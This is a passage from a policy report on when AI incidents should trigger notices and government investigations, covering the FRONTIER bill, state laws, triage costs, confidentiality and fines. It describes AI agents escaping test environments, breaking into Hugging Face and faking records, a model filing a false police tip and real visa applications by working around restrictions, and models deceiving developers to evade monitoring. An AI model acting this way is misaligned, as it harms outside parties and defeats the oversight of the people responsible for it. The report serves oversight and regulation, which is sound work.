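These figures are invented, but a preservation order is clearly much less burdensome than a full investigation. Officials should therefore be able to ask questions and order preservation after any notice. They could demand documents, testimony and access to the model after a death, after a written finding of potential severity, or when a developer fails to answer. Suspension does the most harm when used needlessly, but failing to act is also far more harmful when a catastrophe is imminent, so the probability required for suspension need not be higher.

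Ortega would set a lower threshold, allowing the agency to gather evidence after any event that weakened one of a developer's safety claims. The agency could then require every relevant developer to fix the weakness it found. That would spread lessons quickly, and the proposal covers only extreme threats to national security. But even an event that barely weakened a claim could give the government access to a company's internal systems.

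These rules help only if officials know whom to investigate. Hugging Face published its account of the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers, along with rules on which data developers must preserve.

### Applying the $1 billion test

A large financial loss might seem the clearest threshold for an investigation. The three state laws and the FRONTIER bill already include a suitable figure in their definitions of catastrophic risk, more than $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident. None of them uses this figure to open an investigation, but a legislature seeking a higher threshold might well borrow it.

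Property can be tangible or intangible, and a fall in the value of shares does not count toward the figure, but the laws do not mention lost income or the cost of recovery. If a model acting without human oversight attacked a logistics company, it would therefore be hard to say whether the figure includes the company's lost income and recovery costs.

| Loss | Amount | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
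| Ruined servers and warehouse machinery | $250 million | Yes |
| Permanently erased data | $200 million | Probably, as intangible property |
| Money stolen from accounts | $150 million | Yes |
| Sales lost while systems were down | $500 million | Unclear |
| Overtime and consultants during recovery | $200 million | Unclear |
| Fall in the company's market value | $2 billion | No |

The first three losses total $600 million, or $1.3 billion with the two unclear ones. Whether the attack meets the test therefore depends on a legal question the statutes do not resolve.

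A law does not have to set a minimum amount of damage. In SB 53's whistleblower protections, for example, the definition of a critical safety incident includes access to model weights that results in any damage to, or loss of, property.

The laws also do not say who should estimate the damage. For incident reports, the developer would have to make the first estimate, although it may know little about a victim's losses. The victim knows more, but might exaggerate for an insurance claim or play down the damage to reassure customers. Shipping law avoids some of this difficulty by relying on an initial estimate and a named official.

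Early estimates can also be badly wrong. Suppose officials first put a loss at $400 million, and such estimates fall within a factor of 2.5 of the final figure about two times in three. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 16 per cent chance that the final loss will exceed $1 billion. Officials who wait for a best estimate above $1 billion could lose months. They could start sooner under a rule that required only a reasonable chance of the loss exceeding $1 billion.

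The laws also do not define a "single incident." Suppose criminals find a flaw that lets them use a model to attack corporate networks, and over six weeks it hits four companies, causing $300 million in property damage at each. The developer could treat each attack as a separate incident, well below the threshold, but a prosecutor could argue that the shared flaw makes them one incident, whose $1.2 billion in damage exceeds it.

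Losses from real cyberattacks are often spread in this way. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. The shipping company Maersk estimated its loss at up to $300 million, and FedEx at about $400 million. Much of this was lost business, which might not count as property damage.

A legislature that wanted a financial threshold could add together losses with a common cause, include the cost of recovery, and name the official who makes the estimate. It would still need another threshold for near misses.

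The four $300 million attacks might matter even if they counted separately, because four successful attacks make a billion-dollar one easier to foresee. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce could therefore consider suspending the model before any single loss reached $1 billion.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers unreleased models, and an order normally extends to modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

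The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. After receiving the order, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order would require a written finding with reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

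The Secretary may have only five days to issue a final order after the hearing decision. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer requests a hearing on 11 March. The decision is due by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April. The Secretary must issue the final order before then.

A developer that violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for six weeks without ordinary court review. That is a serious power to give one official, although the short time limits and the duty to notify Congress within three days restrain it somewhat.

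The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that is still far off. The definition might already be met if a developer's own tests showed that a model could help make a biological weapon. A court would probably expect some urgency, given the section's title and purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

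### Reports without subpoenas

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The main objection to the bill is that it gives officials no subpoena power, so the Secretary might have to decide whether to stop a model without being able to find out what the model did.

For the largest companies, the bill does offer a partial substitute. Very large developers, which have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them at least every six months. The Under Secretary for AI Security can order an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident. The assessor can see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The Under Secretary can then ask for the full report and the materials behind it.

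This could work as an investigation by proxy, but it has several limits. The assessor judges whether the developer manages catastrophic risk adequately, so the report might include little about what caused a particular incident. The developer chooses and pays the assessor. Developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the government licenses the first suitable organisation, so assessments might not start until well after the bill becomes law. The bill sets no fine for refusing to give the Under Secretary the supporting materials, although the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance.

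Only a handful of companies would qualify as very large. A smaller developer that trained a frontier model would have to report the model's escape, but the Under Secretary could not order an assessment. If the developer was large enough to need an annual audit, officials could read it, but the bill is unclear about how much they would see. The section on audits mentions only a redacted copy, while another clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

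The Attorney General could also obtain documents through the court process by suing a developer for failing to report. But that requires a suspected violation, so a developer that filed a brief, accurate notice on time would give the government no grounds to sue.

An emergency order might become the fastest way for officials to get information, because a suspended developer has a strong incentive to produce evidence that its model is safe. A power to demand documents would let officials learn the same facts without shutting down a product that millions of people use.

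### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried an investigative body without subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under an executive order, modelling it on the NTSB. Officials and private experts reviewed major cybersecurity incidents together, but Congress had never established the board by law, and companies could refuse its requests.

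The board still achieved a good deal. In 2024 it published a review of how hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion by avoiding a series of errors. Microsoft had also published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked whether it planned to do so.

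The review shows that a respected body can get useful answers without compulsion, especially from a company that sells heavily to the government. An AI developer with few public contracts might have less reason to cooperate. The board also had no firm obligation to investigate particular cases. The executive order told it to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies breached several federal agencies, but the board reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead.

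In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security issued a memo dismissing the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had published three reviews in three years, and the dismissals stopped its fourth, an investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies.

The board needed a statute so that officials could not abolish it by memo, and it needed subpoena power in case a company refused to help. The NTSB has both and has operated since 1967. Congress can still cut a statutory body's budget, and a president can appoint people who do little, but closing it requires a vote of Congress.

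The FRONTIER bill would establish the Under Secretary's job in statute, which is an improvement on the board's position. But the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for no fixed term, and the bill provides no separate budget for incident work. An official who investigated a politically favoured company could lose the job without Congress having a say.

### Consumer law and the Federal Trade Commission

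A threshold in an AI law binds only officials who act under that law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection across most of the economy, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

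The FTC can investigate possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The agency does not first have to show that a model has killed anyone, caused $1 billion in damage or escaped its developer's control. It therefore already has something close to a standing power to demand documents and testimony from AI developers. California's attorney general used a similar power under state law before suing OpenAI.

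Consumer laws focus on what companies told their customers, which may have little to do with why an agent attacked a server. An agency can also choose its targets without making any finding about the danger, and companies may not know in advance what would lead to a demand. Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FRONTIER bill would leave this route open. It would override state laws on frontier AI reporting but preserve state laws that apply to businesses generally. It would also make emergency orders the only way for a federal agency to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but that limit would not cover a demand for documents, which does not restrict a model.

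A developer deciding how much to write in a notice will therefore consider which other agencies might see it. California can already pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York will be able to pass them to any other government body. A notice about an escape that hurt nobody could reach the FTC within days, and the FTC could demand the developer's internal records without meeting an AI law's investigation threshold.

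## Deadlines, follow-up reports and the decision to escalate

A case can go through seven steps, ending with officials' decision on whether to use their investigative powers. The developer detects an event, forms a reasonable belief that the law covers it, sends a first notice, preserves the evidence and files a fuller report. Officials then triage the case, which means judging how urgent it is, and either escalate it to an investigation or close it with reasons. Some steps overlap. A developer should preserve evidence as soon as staff suspect an incident, and officials can start triage before the fuller report arrives.

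Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show how much time can pass before a reporting deadline even starts.

### From the event to its detection

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form and claimed to remember someone who matched the description on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records. It had gone to spam, and no detective had seen it.

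The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of the delay was in detection. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and 9 more to tell the police.

| Rule | Police learn of the tip | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 7 October | 81 |
| Notice within 15 days of discovery | By 13 October | 87 |
| Notice within 72 hours of discovery | By 1 October | 75 |
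| Notice on the day of discovery | 28 September | 72 |
| Discovery within a week, then notice within 72 hours | By 28 July | 10 |

No reporting deadline could have brought the notice forward by more than nine days.

Slow detection can also let an error happen again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one real visa application in May and 19 in August. If Anthropic had found the May application within a few weeks and changed the test, it could probably have prevented the other 19. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications led the White House task force on advanced AI to tell companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately, which they can do only after they notice it.

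Developers often have to search for these events. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a review of records from tests in which a misconfiguration connected models to the open internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. Even if the four cases left traces in ten transcripts, someone who read 10,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of seeing one.

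A legislature can help developers detect incidents sooner by requiring them to look for them. For example, it could give them a week to search the records of any test that can reach live websites. Automated tools could do most of this work, and the duty need not cover customers' private conversations. Each notice should also state when the event happened and when staff found it, so that officials can see which developers are slow to detect problems.

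Outsiders can help too, as Hugging Face did when it noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The Philadelphia police had the false tip all along but had no reason to think an AI model wrote it. GovAI's proposal to trace agents to their developers would make records like this tip more useful.

### Reasonable belief and the first notice

The reporting deadline should start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, because by then it has evidence and officials can still warn people. Suppose a monitoring tool shows a large transfer of data from a server that holds a model's weights. This justifies only a suspicion of theft, since a routine backup could explain it. If staff then find that the data went to an unknown address and that its size matches the weights file, they have a reasonable belief that someone has stolen the weights, and the deadline should start.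 A forensic report might not confirm the theft until six weeks later.

Staff may struggle to draw this line during an incident. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado recommend agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes for legal tests and testing them on real incidents. For instance, a developer and its regulator could agree that any unexplained transfer of more than a tenth of a weights file is enough to establish a reasonable belief.

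The law should also specify whose belief starts the deadline. If the deadline started only once senior managers understood an event, companies with poor internal communication would get more time, as OpenAI would have after its agents first reached the internet in May 2026. A better rule would start the deadline when anyone responsible for monitoring or security has the facts.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that some early deadlines implicitly require the developer to have already found the root cause. Companies then either send unreliable reports or face an unrealistic burden. This is a good reason to keep the first notice short, but it does not justify a later deadline, because the developer can explain the cause in the fuller report.

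| First notice, within days | Fuller report, within weeks |
|---|---|
| When the event happened and when staff found it | Why it happened, and why detection took as long as it did |
| The model, its version, and whether it was in testing, internal use or public release | The model's instructions and the safeguards in place |
| What staff have observed so far | The full sequence of events and the number of agents or accounts involved |
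| Whether the danger continues, and whether the developer has stopped or restarted the activity | What the developer has changed and how it tested the change |
| Who outside the company is affected, and whether they know | The harm and an estimate of its cost |
| What is still unknown, and whom officials can call | Competing explanations and the evidence for each |

The most useful information a report can add to what the state laws already require is whether the danger continues and who else is affected, because officials may need to act on either fact the same day.

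Anthropic could have written such a notice about the Philadelphia tip on 28 September in perhaps twenty minutes. It would have named the model and the website, given both dates, and explained that it did not yet know whether detectives had acted on the tip. The developer should also tell the affected organisation, without waiting for the state to do so.

A public statement is a poor substitute for this notice because it may sensibly leave out names that officials need. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), for example, does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

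### Preserving evidence and explaining the cause

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a proposal posted to invite criticism, devotes the first six hours to securing evidence. Staff would save the logs, record the versions of the model and the test, and document every prompt and output before anyone settles on an explanation. Xiyue puts evidence first because the developer has the fastest access to it but also has commercial and political reasons to reach a conclusion quickly.

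A duty to preserve evidence after detection may come too late if detection is slow. If a company deletes its test logs after 30 days and detects an incident 72 days after it happened, the relevant logs are already gone. A law therefore also needs to require companies to keep records for a minimum period, whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong. A six-month minimum for tests that can reach live systems would have covered both Anthropic cases.

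According to Hoefer, the federal guidance of October 2026 calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and a report on the lessons. It also calls for developers to strengthen their controls before restarting the systems. Strengthening controls first matters because OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet the day after the company restarted its evaluations in July. A fuller report due after 30 days would have come too late for anyone to question the restart, so the first notice should cover it.

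The fuller report should separate what staff observed from what they infer. Xiyue would also have developers rank the competing explanations, state their confidence in each, list missing evidence and record disagreements among the investigators. After the Hugging Face breach, outside investigators corrected OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive. If OpenAI had labelled the motive as an inference, officials would have known which part of the account to check.

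Xiyue wants an independent evaluator to have secure access to the evidence within the first day. That may be worth arranging for a theft of model weights, but excessive for most notices. GovAI focuses on what happens afterwards, recommending that developers make plans to fix the failures and that someone check that they carry them out. Officials could do this by asking for the results of a repeat test.

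### Triage, referral and closure

During triage, an official reads the notice, calls the developer's contact and looks for earlier cases with a similar cause. The official then decides whether to close the case, keep it open until the fuller report arrives, refer it to another agency or escalate it.

Referral to other regulators deserves more attention than it usually gets. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing regulators may already have the authority to deal with risks that incident reports uncover. If a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice about a medical device, for example, the medical device regulator may be better placed to act than an AI office.

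Under Xiyue's approach, experts determine what happened, but accountable officials decide what to do, because halting access to a model raises questions of cost and law that technical knowledge can't settle. The record should show who decided, when and on what basis.

A decision to close a case also needs reasons, though two sentences will often be enough. An official who later receives a similar notice can then see why a colleague thought the first one harmless, and reopen the case if that reason no longer holds. A file of closed cases would also help to improve the law by showing which entries on the list mostly produce trivial notices. Bommasani and colleagues recommend ways to change thresholds over time, including replacing the measure itself.

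Triage needs a deadline as well. A 72-hour notice of the June alert at OpenAI would have been due by 30 June 2026. If officials then had five working days to decide whether to escalate, their decision would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. With ten working days, they could have waited until 15 July, after the attack had ended.

### Reasons to escalate other than harm

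The most detailed proposal for escalation concerns international responses. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out a sequence of questions for deciding whether an incident needs several governments to coordinate:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and does the incident fall outside excluded fields such as military use?
2. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy a model's weights out of secure storage, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
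3. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
4. How severe is the harm on a five-level scale, will it spread across borders, and can anyone reverse it?
5. If the incident was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share? If so, send an alert.

The test escalated five of the ten incidents and alleged incidents it was tried on, produced alerts for two and discarded three. A national office would ask different questions about borders, but it could use most of the test's other questions.

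The early triggers fall under the second question. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that justify them: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Theft of model weights can meet all three. It can meet the third because the developer sees the theft but not what the thief does with the copy. The model for this rule is the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report even a single case of smallpox.

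The test requires confirmed AI involvement before it applies the early trigger for weapons, which is a weakness. It discarded one of the ten incidents, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A national office should keep such a case open until it knows whether a model helped.

Repetition can justify escalation even when each event is minor. Gomez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images of people an hour. Reviewing each image separately would have hidden the scale of the harm. For frontier models, a useful rule is to escalate when an event recurs after the developer knew its cause, because the developer has then either failed to fix it or not tried. The rule should also cover causes the developer should have known about, so that developers don't benefit from failing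 to investigate.

Some harms can't be counted as separate events. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a baseline for such problems and escalating when the rate rises abnormally. They acknowledge that this requires shared definitions and continuous data, which do not yet exist. Until then, these figures fit better in regular risk summaries than in incident notices.

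Harm to outsiders is another reason to look more closely. Officials may need compulsory powers to combine the developer's records of what its model did with the affected organisation's records of what happened next. But contact with an outsider should not be enough by itself, or officials would have to investigate every time a model sent a web form to the wrong place. Contact should count more if the outsider runs something important, such as a hospital, or if the developer cannot say how far the model got.

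The remaining ground for escalation is an inadequate account, meaning that the developer has ignored a written question, contradicted the victim's records without explanation or deleted logs that it had to keep. A developer that writes "we do not know yet" on the third day has done nothing wrong. As with CISA's subpoena power, this rule gives a developer some control over whether it faces an investigation.

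Officials should also be able to open a case without a notice. Gomez and Machado found that some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists detected them.

### How much work each design creates

Suppose an office receives 400 notices a year, spends six hours triaging each, and finds 20 cases that deserve a 2,000-hour investigation. The total is 400 × 6 + 20 × 2,000 = 42,400 hours a year. These figures are invented, but 2,000 hours is reasonably cautious. The NTSB's marine office has roughly 1,000 staff hours for each accident, judging by its staff and caseload, and AI incidents probably take longer to investigate.

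The other two designs are to investigate everything and to act only after harm. Suppose 4 of the 20 serious cases have already hurt someone.

| Design | Investigations | Hours a year | Full-time staff, at 1,600 hours each | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every notice | 400 | 800,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Triage every notice and investigate 20 | 20 | 42,400 | 27 | 0 |
| Require notice, and investigate, only after harm | 4 | About 8,000 | 5 | 16 |

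The harm-only rule takes less than a fifth of the work of the two-threshold design, but nearly all the difference comes from leaving out 16 investigations. Triage accounts for only 2,400 of the two-threshold design's 42,400 hours.

Ten times as many notices would mean about 50 per cent more work for the office, which bears on the concern that low notification thresholds will overwhelm officials. If the office received 4,000 notices and everything else stayed the same, triage would take 24,000 hours and the total would rise to 64,000. The office would have to pay for 13 more people, but that is a small fraction of the 500 it would need to investigate 400 cases.

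The calculation assumes that officials choose the right 20 cases, which they will not always do. If they recognised only 12 of the serious cases and spent the other 8 investigations on harmless ones, their workload would be the same, and they would still investigate three times as many serious cases as an office that waited for harm.

In 2024, CISA estimated that its proposed rule on cyber incidents would cost about $2.6 billion over eleven years, with companies paying $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. It expected about 210,000 reports over that period, so the government would spend about $5,700 per report, or $109 million a year.

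At $100 an hour, the 42,400 hours in the example would cost $4.2 million a year, or $10,600 per notice. The cost per notice is higher than CISA's because one case in twenty gets a full investigation, but the annual total is about 4 per cent of CISA's. The comparison is rough because CISA's estimate includes computer systems and other overheads that the example leaves out.

CISA expected companies to spend more on reading the rule and keeping records than on writing reports. For frontier AI, reading the rule would cost little in total because few companies would have to do it. Keeping records could cost more, given that Anthropic alone had 481 million transcripts to search.

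### An illustrative rule

The following illustrative draft combines the two thresholds. It is not the text of any bill. "Loss of control" has the meaning proposed earlier for California's entry.

> 1. A developer must send a first notice within 72 hours of reasonably believing that (a) someone has gained unauthorised access to a model's weights; (b) it has lost control of a model; (c) a model has deceived it to evade monitoring; (d) a model has given false information to a public body without being specifically instructed to; or (e) a model has contributed to a death, a serious injury or a loss above $10 million. Entries (a) to (d) apply even if nobody is harmed.
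> 2. The developer must preserve the relevant logs and the version of the model as soon as it suspects such an event, and must send a fuller report within 30 days of the first notice.
> 3. Within five working days of the first notice, officials must close the case, refer it, keep it open or escalate it, and must record their reasons.
> 4. Officials may use investigative powers after finding in writing that (a) a model contributed to a death or serious injury, or there is a reasonable chance that it contributed to a loss above $500 million, counting recovery costs and adding up losses with a common cause; (b) an outsider has copied a model's weights; (c) a developer lost control of a model, and at most one further failure would have allowed harm as grave as that in (a); (d) an event has recurred after the developer knew, or should have known, its cause; or (e) the developer's account is still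 inadequate after a written request.

| Event | First notice? | Decision after triage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, under 1(b) | Escalate under 4(c) |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | Yes, under 1(d) | Close |
| Claude files 20 real visa applications | Yes, under 1(b) | Keep open |
| A thief copies a model's weights and harms nobody (hypothetical) | Yes, under 1(a) | Escalate under 4(b) |
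| A model causes a $600 million loss and injures nobody (hypothetical) | Yes, under 1(e) | Escalate under 4(a) |

The definition shared by California, New York and Illinois would not require a report of any of these events, unless the agents' faked records in the Hugging Face case fell under its entry on deception.

The Hugging Face breach meets 4(c) because no safeguard at OpenAI was still stopping the agents. Officials might also have been able to escalate before the breach. Agents had exploited the package server in May, so their takeover of the same server in June could count as a recurrence under 4(d). An investigation opened on 8 July would not have found the cause in three days, but officials could have demanded an explanation for the restarted evaluations.

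The false tip is hard to classify. ABC News quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", and the test used randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic could therefore argue that the model stayed within its limits and that nobody lost control of it. Entry 1(d) removes that argument, but it would not cover an agent that makes a mistake on a tax return, because the user asked for the return. The notice would also depend on whether Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, used enough computing power in training to count as a frontier model.

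Officials could close the case once Anthropic had confirmed that the same test had not sent false information to other public bodies. The tip was vague and no detective saw it. Anthropic was lucky, because the spam filter was not its own safeguard, but serious harm would have required several more errors.

The decision to escalate the visa applications depends on when Anthropic learned of the first one, which an official could find out with a phone call. If staff found the May application before August and left the test unchanged, the other 19 are a recurrence and officials could escalate. If staff found all 20 together, officials would have to decide whether three months was too long to go without noticing a real application on a government website.

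Officials might also ask whether the tip and the visa forms had the same cause. According to Fortune, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it disclosed as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That description fits the visa forms, which the model submitted after a practice version failed to load. It fits the tip less well, because nothing had blocked the model. Officials who treated the two as one problem because both involved web forms could ask Anthropic for the wrong fix.

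The theft of the weights qualifies for investigation on the day of the notice, whereas an engineer opening a weights file with an expired permission would require only a notice. The $600 million loss is harder to classify early because the first estimate may be much lower. If officials first hear of a $300 million loss, and such estimates are as unreliable as those in the previous section, there is about a 29 per cent chance that the final figure will exceed $500 million. Under the "reasonable chance" wording, officials could start investigating then, while the developer still has the logs.

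## Confidentiality, penalties and the incentive to report

Officials can triage only the incidents that developers find and describe candidly. Developers have reasons to avoid doing either, since a company faces no lawsuit or bad headlines over an escape that nobody outside it knows about.

Separate thresholds should make it less risky to send a first notice, because the notice does not by itself open an investigation. Most of that benefit disappears if the notice can reach a prosecutor, a plaintiff's lawyer or a journalist.

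### What a developer gains by staying silent

Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment without hurting anyone, and staff detect the escape. Let *C* be the cost of writing a notice and *P* the penalty for failing to send one. Let *L* be the cost of the lawsuits, inquiries and publicity that follow if outsiders learn of the escape, and *q* the chance that they learn of it without a notice.

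Silence costs the developer *q*(*L* + *P*) on average. Reporting costs *C* + *L* if nothing protects the notice. If the law keeps the notice from adding to the developer's exposure, reporting costs *C* + *qL* on average, which is less than the cost of silence whenever *C* < *qP*.

The table assumes that a notice costs $5,000 to write, exposure costs $2 million, and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of finding out.

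| Rule | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected notice, $1 million fine for silence | $2,005,000 | $300,000 |
| Protected notice, $1 million fine | $205,000 | $300,000 |
| Unprotected notice, $120 million fine | $2,005,000 | $12,200,000 |

These figures are invented, and some companies would report even at a loss. Still, a legislature can make reporting the cheaper choice by protecting the notice or raising the fine for not reporting.

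Neither method makes a developer look for incidents. A developer that never notices the escape has no reasonable belief that one occurred, so it owes no fine. Its average cost is $200,000, which is less than any figure in the table even before counting what it saves on monitoring. A heavy fine with no protection especially discourages monitoring, because a developer that finds something must either report it and accept the full exposure or risk the fine. A reporting law therefore also needs a duty to search, such as the one-week review of test records suggested in the previous section.

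Protection for reports matters less when outsiders are likely to learn of an incident anyway. California's attorney general sued OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed two developers, both under general consumer law. Hugging Face had found the attack on its own systems, so keeping OpenAI's notice confidential would have changed little. Confidentiality would matter much more for an escape that stays inside the company, the kind of event a low notification threshold is meant to reveal.

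### What the laws and bills protect

| | California | New York | Illinois | AI Incident Reporting bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public request the notice? | No | No | No | No |
| Can an opponent use the notice in court against the developer? | The AI law does not prevent it | The AI law does not prevent it | The AI law does not prevent it | Only in a case about the reporting duty itself |
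| Who else may receive it? | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Any other government body | The same bodies as in California; the attorney general receives it directly | Other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement |
| Largest fine for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $2 million, with each day a separate offence |

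An exemption from public-records law stops a journalist from requesting a notice, but it does not stop a plaintiff from seeking the notice during a lawsuit or an attorney general from relying on it. In Illinois, developers must send their notices to the only official who can sue them for fines under the Act.

New York and Illinois give private citizens no right to sue over a breach of their reporting laws. An injured person could still sue for negligence, because both states preserve remedies under other laws. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that New York's law also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

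New York's exemption from its own records law still applies when the office sends a notice to another government body. But a state can't exempt documents from the federal Freedom of Information Act, so a federal agency holding a copy would need a federal ground for withholding it, such as the protection for trade secrets.

The AI Incident Reporting bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would offer much stronger protection. It would keep the report and material created solely to prepare it out of civil, criminal and administrative cases against the developer. Submitting a report would not waive legal privilege, and agencies that received a copy would have to observe the same limits.

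The words "sole purpose" leave a large gap, because a plaintiff can still demand an account of an escape that an engineer wrote to fix the flaw. Lawyers may then advise engineers to write less down, which would make the next escape harder to prevent. The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, thinks efforts to gather safety data are probably at an impasse and companies need to integrate their legal and engineering departments better. A clause that protects only the lawyers' document would make that integration harder.

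The bill would preserve liability established from information "obtained independently of the report". Suppose an official reads a notice and then demands the agent's logs. The developer could argue that the official would never have asked for them without the notice. Congress should make clear that the protection covers the notice but not records that already existed. Otherwise a developer could shield a whole incident from enforcement by reporting it first.

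Confidentiality would also depend on members of Congress. The Secretary of Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if it described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm and within 30 days otherwise. Any of them could mention the incident at a hearing.

The bill's "Good-faith reporting" section would require the Secretary to design rules that allow for incomplete facts and later additions. Despite its title, the section would not excuse a developer whose honest first account turns out to be wrong, although the Secretary would have to consider good faith when setting a fine.

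The FRONTIER bill would set up a confidential channel for incident reports within 180 days of becoming law. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, it would also exempt licensed assessors' reports from public-records requests and give the assessors broad immunity from lawsuits over harms they assess. These protections may encourage frank assessments, but they give a developer no new reason to report an escape.

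### Fines for failing to report

In California, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can seek it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The fine applies only to large developers, and the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of any such developer's annual revenue.

The AI Incident Reporting bill would fine developers daily, so one that reported an incident 60 days late could owe up to $120 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

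Daily fines also give a developer a reason to report late rather than never. If the fine is a single capped sum, a company that has missed the deadline gains little by reporting. With daily fines, each further day without a report can cost it another $2 million. But officials could use a late report as evidence that the developer missed the deadline. A published discount on fines for developers that come forward before anyone asks would preserve the incentive.

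*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the policy institute IAPS, suggests a refundable bond. Developers would pay it before joining a reporting scheme and get the money back in stages if they took part in good faith. A $50 million bond, for example, might return $10 million a year. The government would already hold the money, so it would not have to sue to collect it. But someone would still have to discover that a developer had withheld information.

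### How American aviation rewards prompt reports

A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations that pilots report within 10 days. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot and does not keep a copy. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders.

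In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using NASA's reporting system after flying through a corner of some controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's order to stay out, and Accascina took it as permission to enter. Nobody was hurt, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision on a busier day. Accascina reported it partly because NASA could not punish anyone and had no commercial interest in the result.

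The system's two million reports prove that pilots will use it, but not that limited immunity is the reason, since pilots also have an obvious interest in flying safely. NASA also ran the railway version, which few companies joined, so a neutral recipient is not enough to ensure participation.

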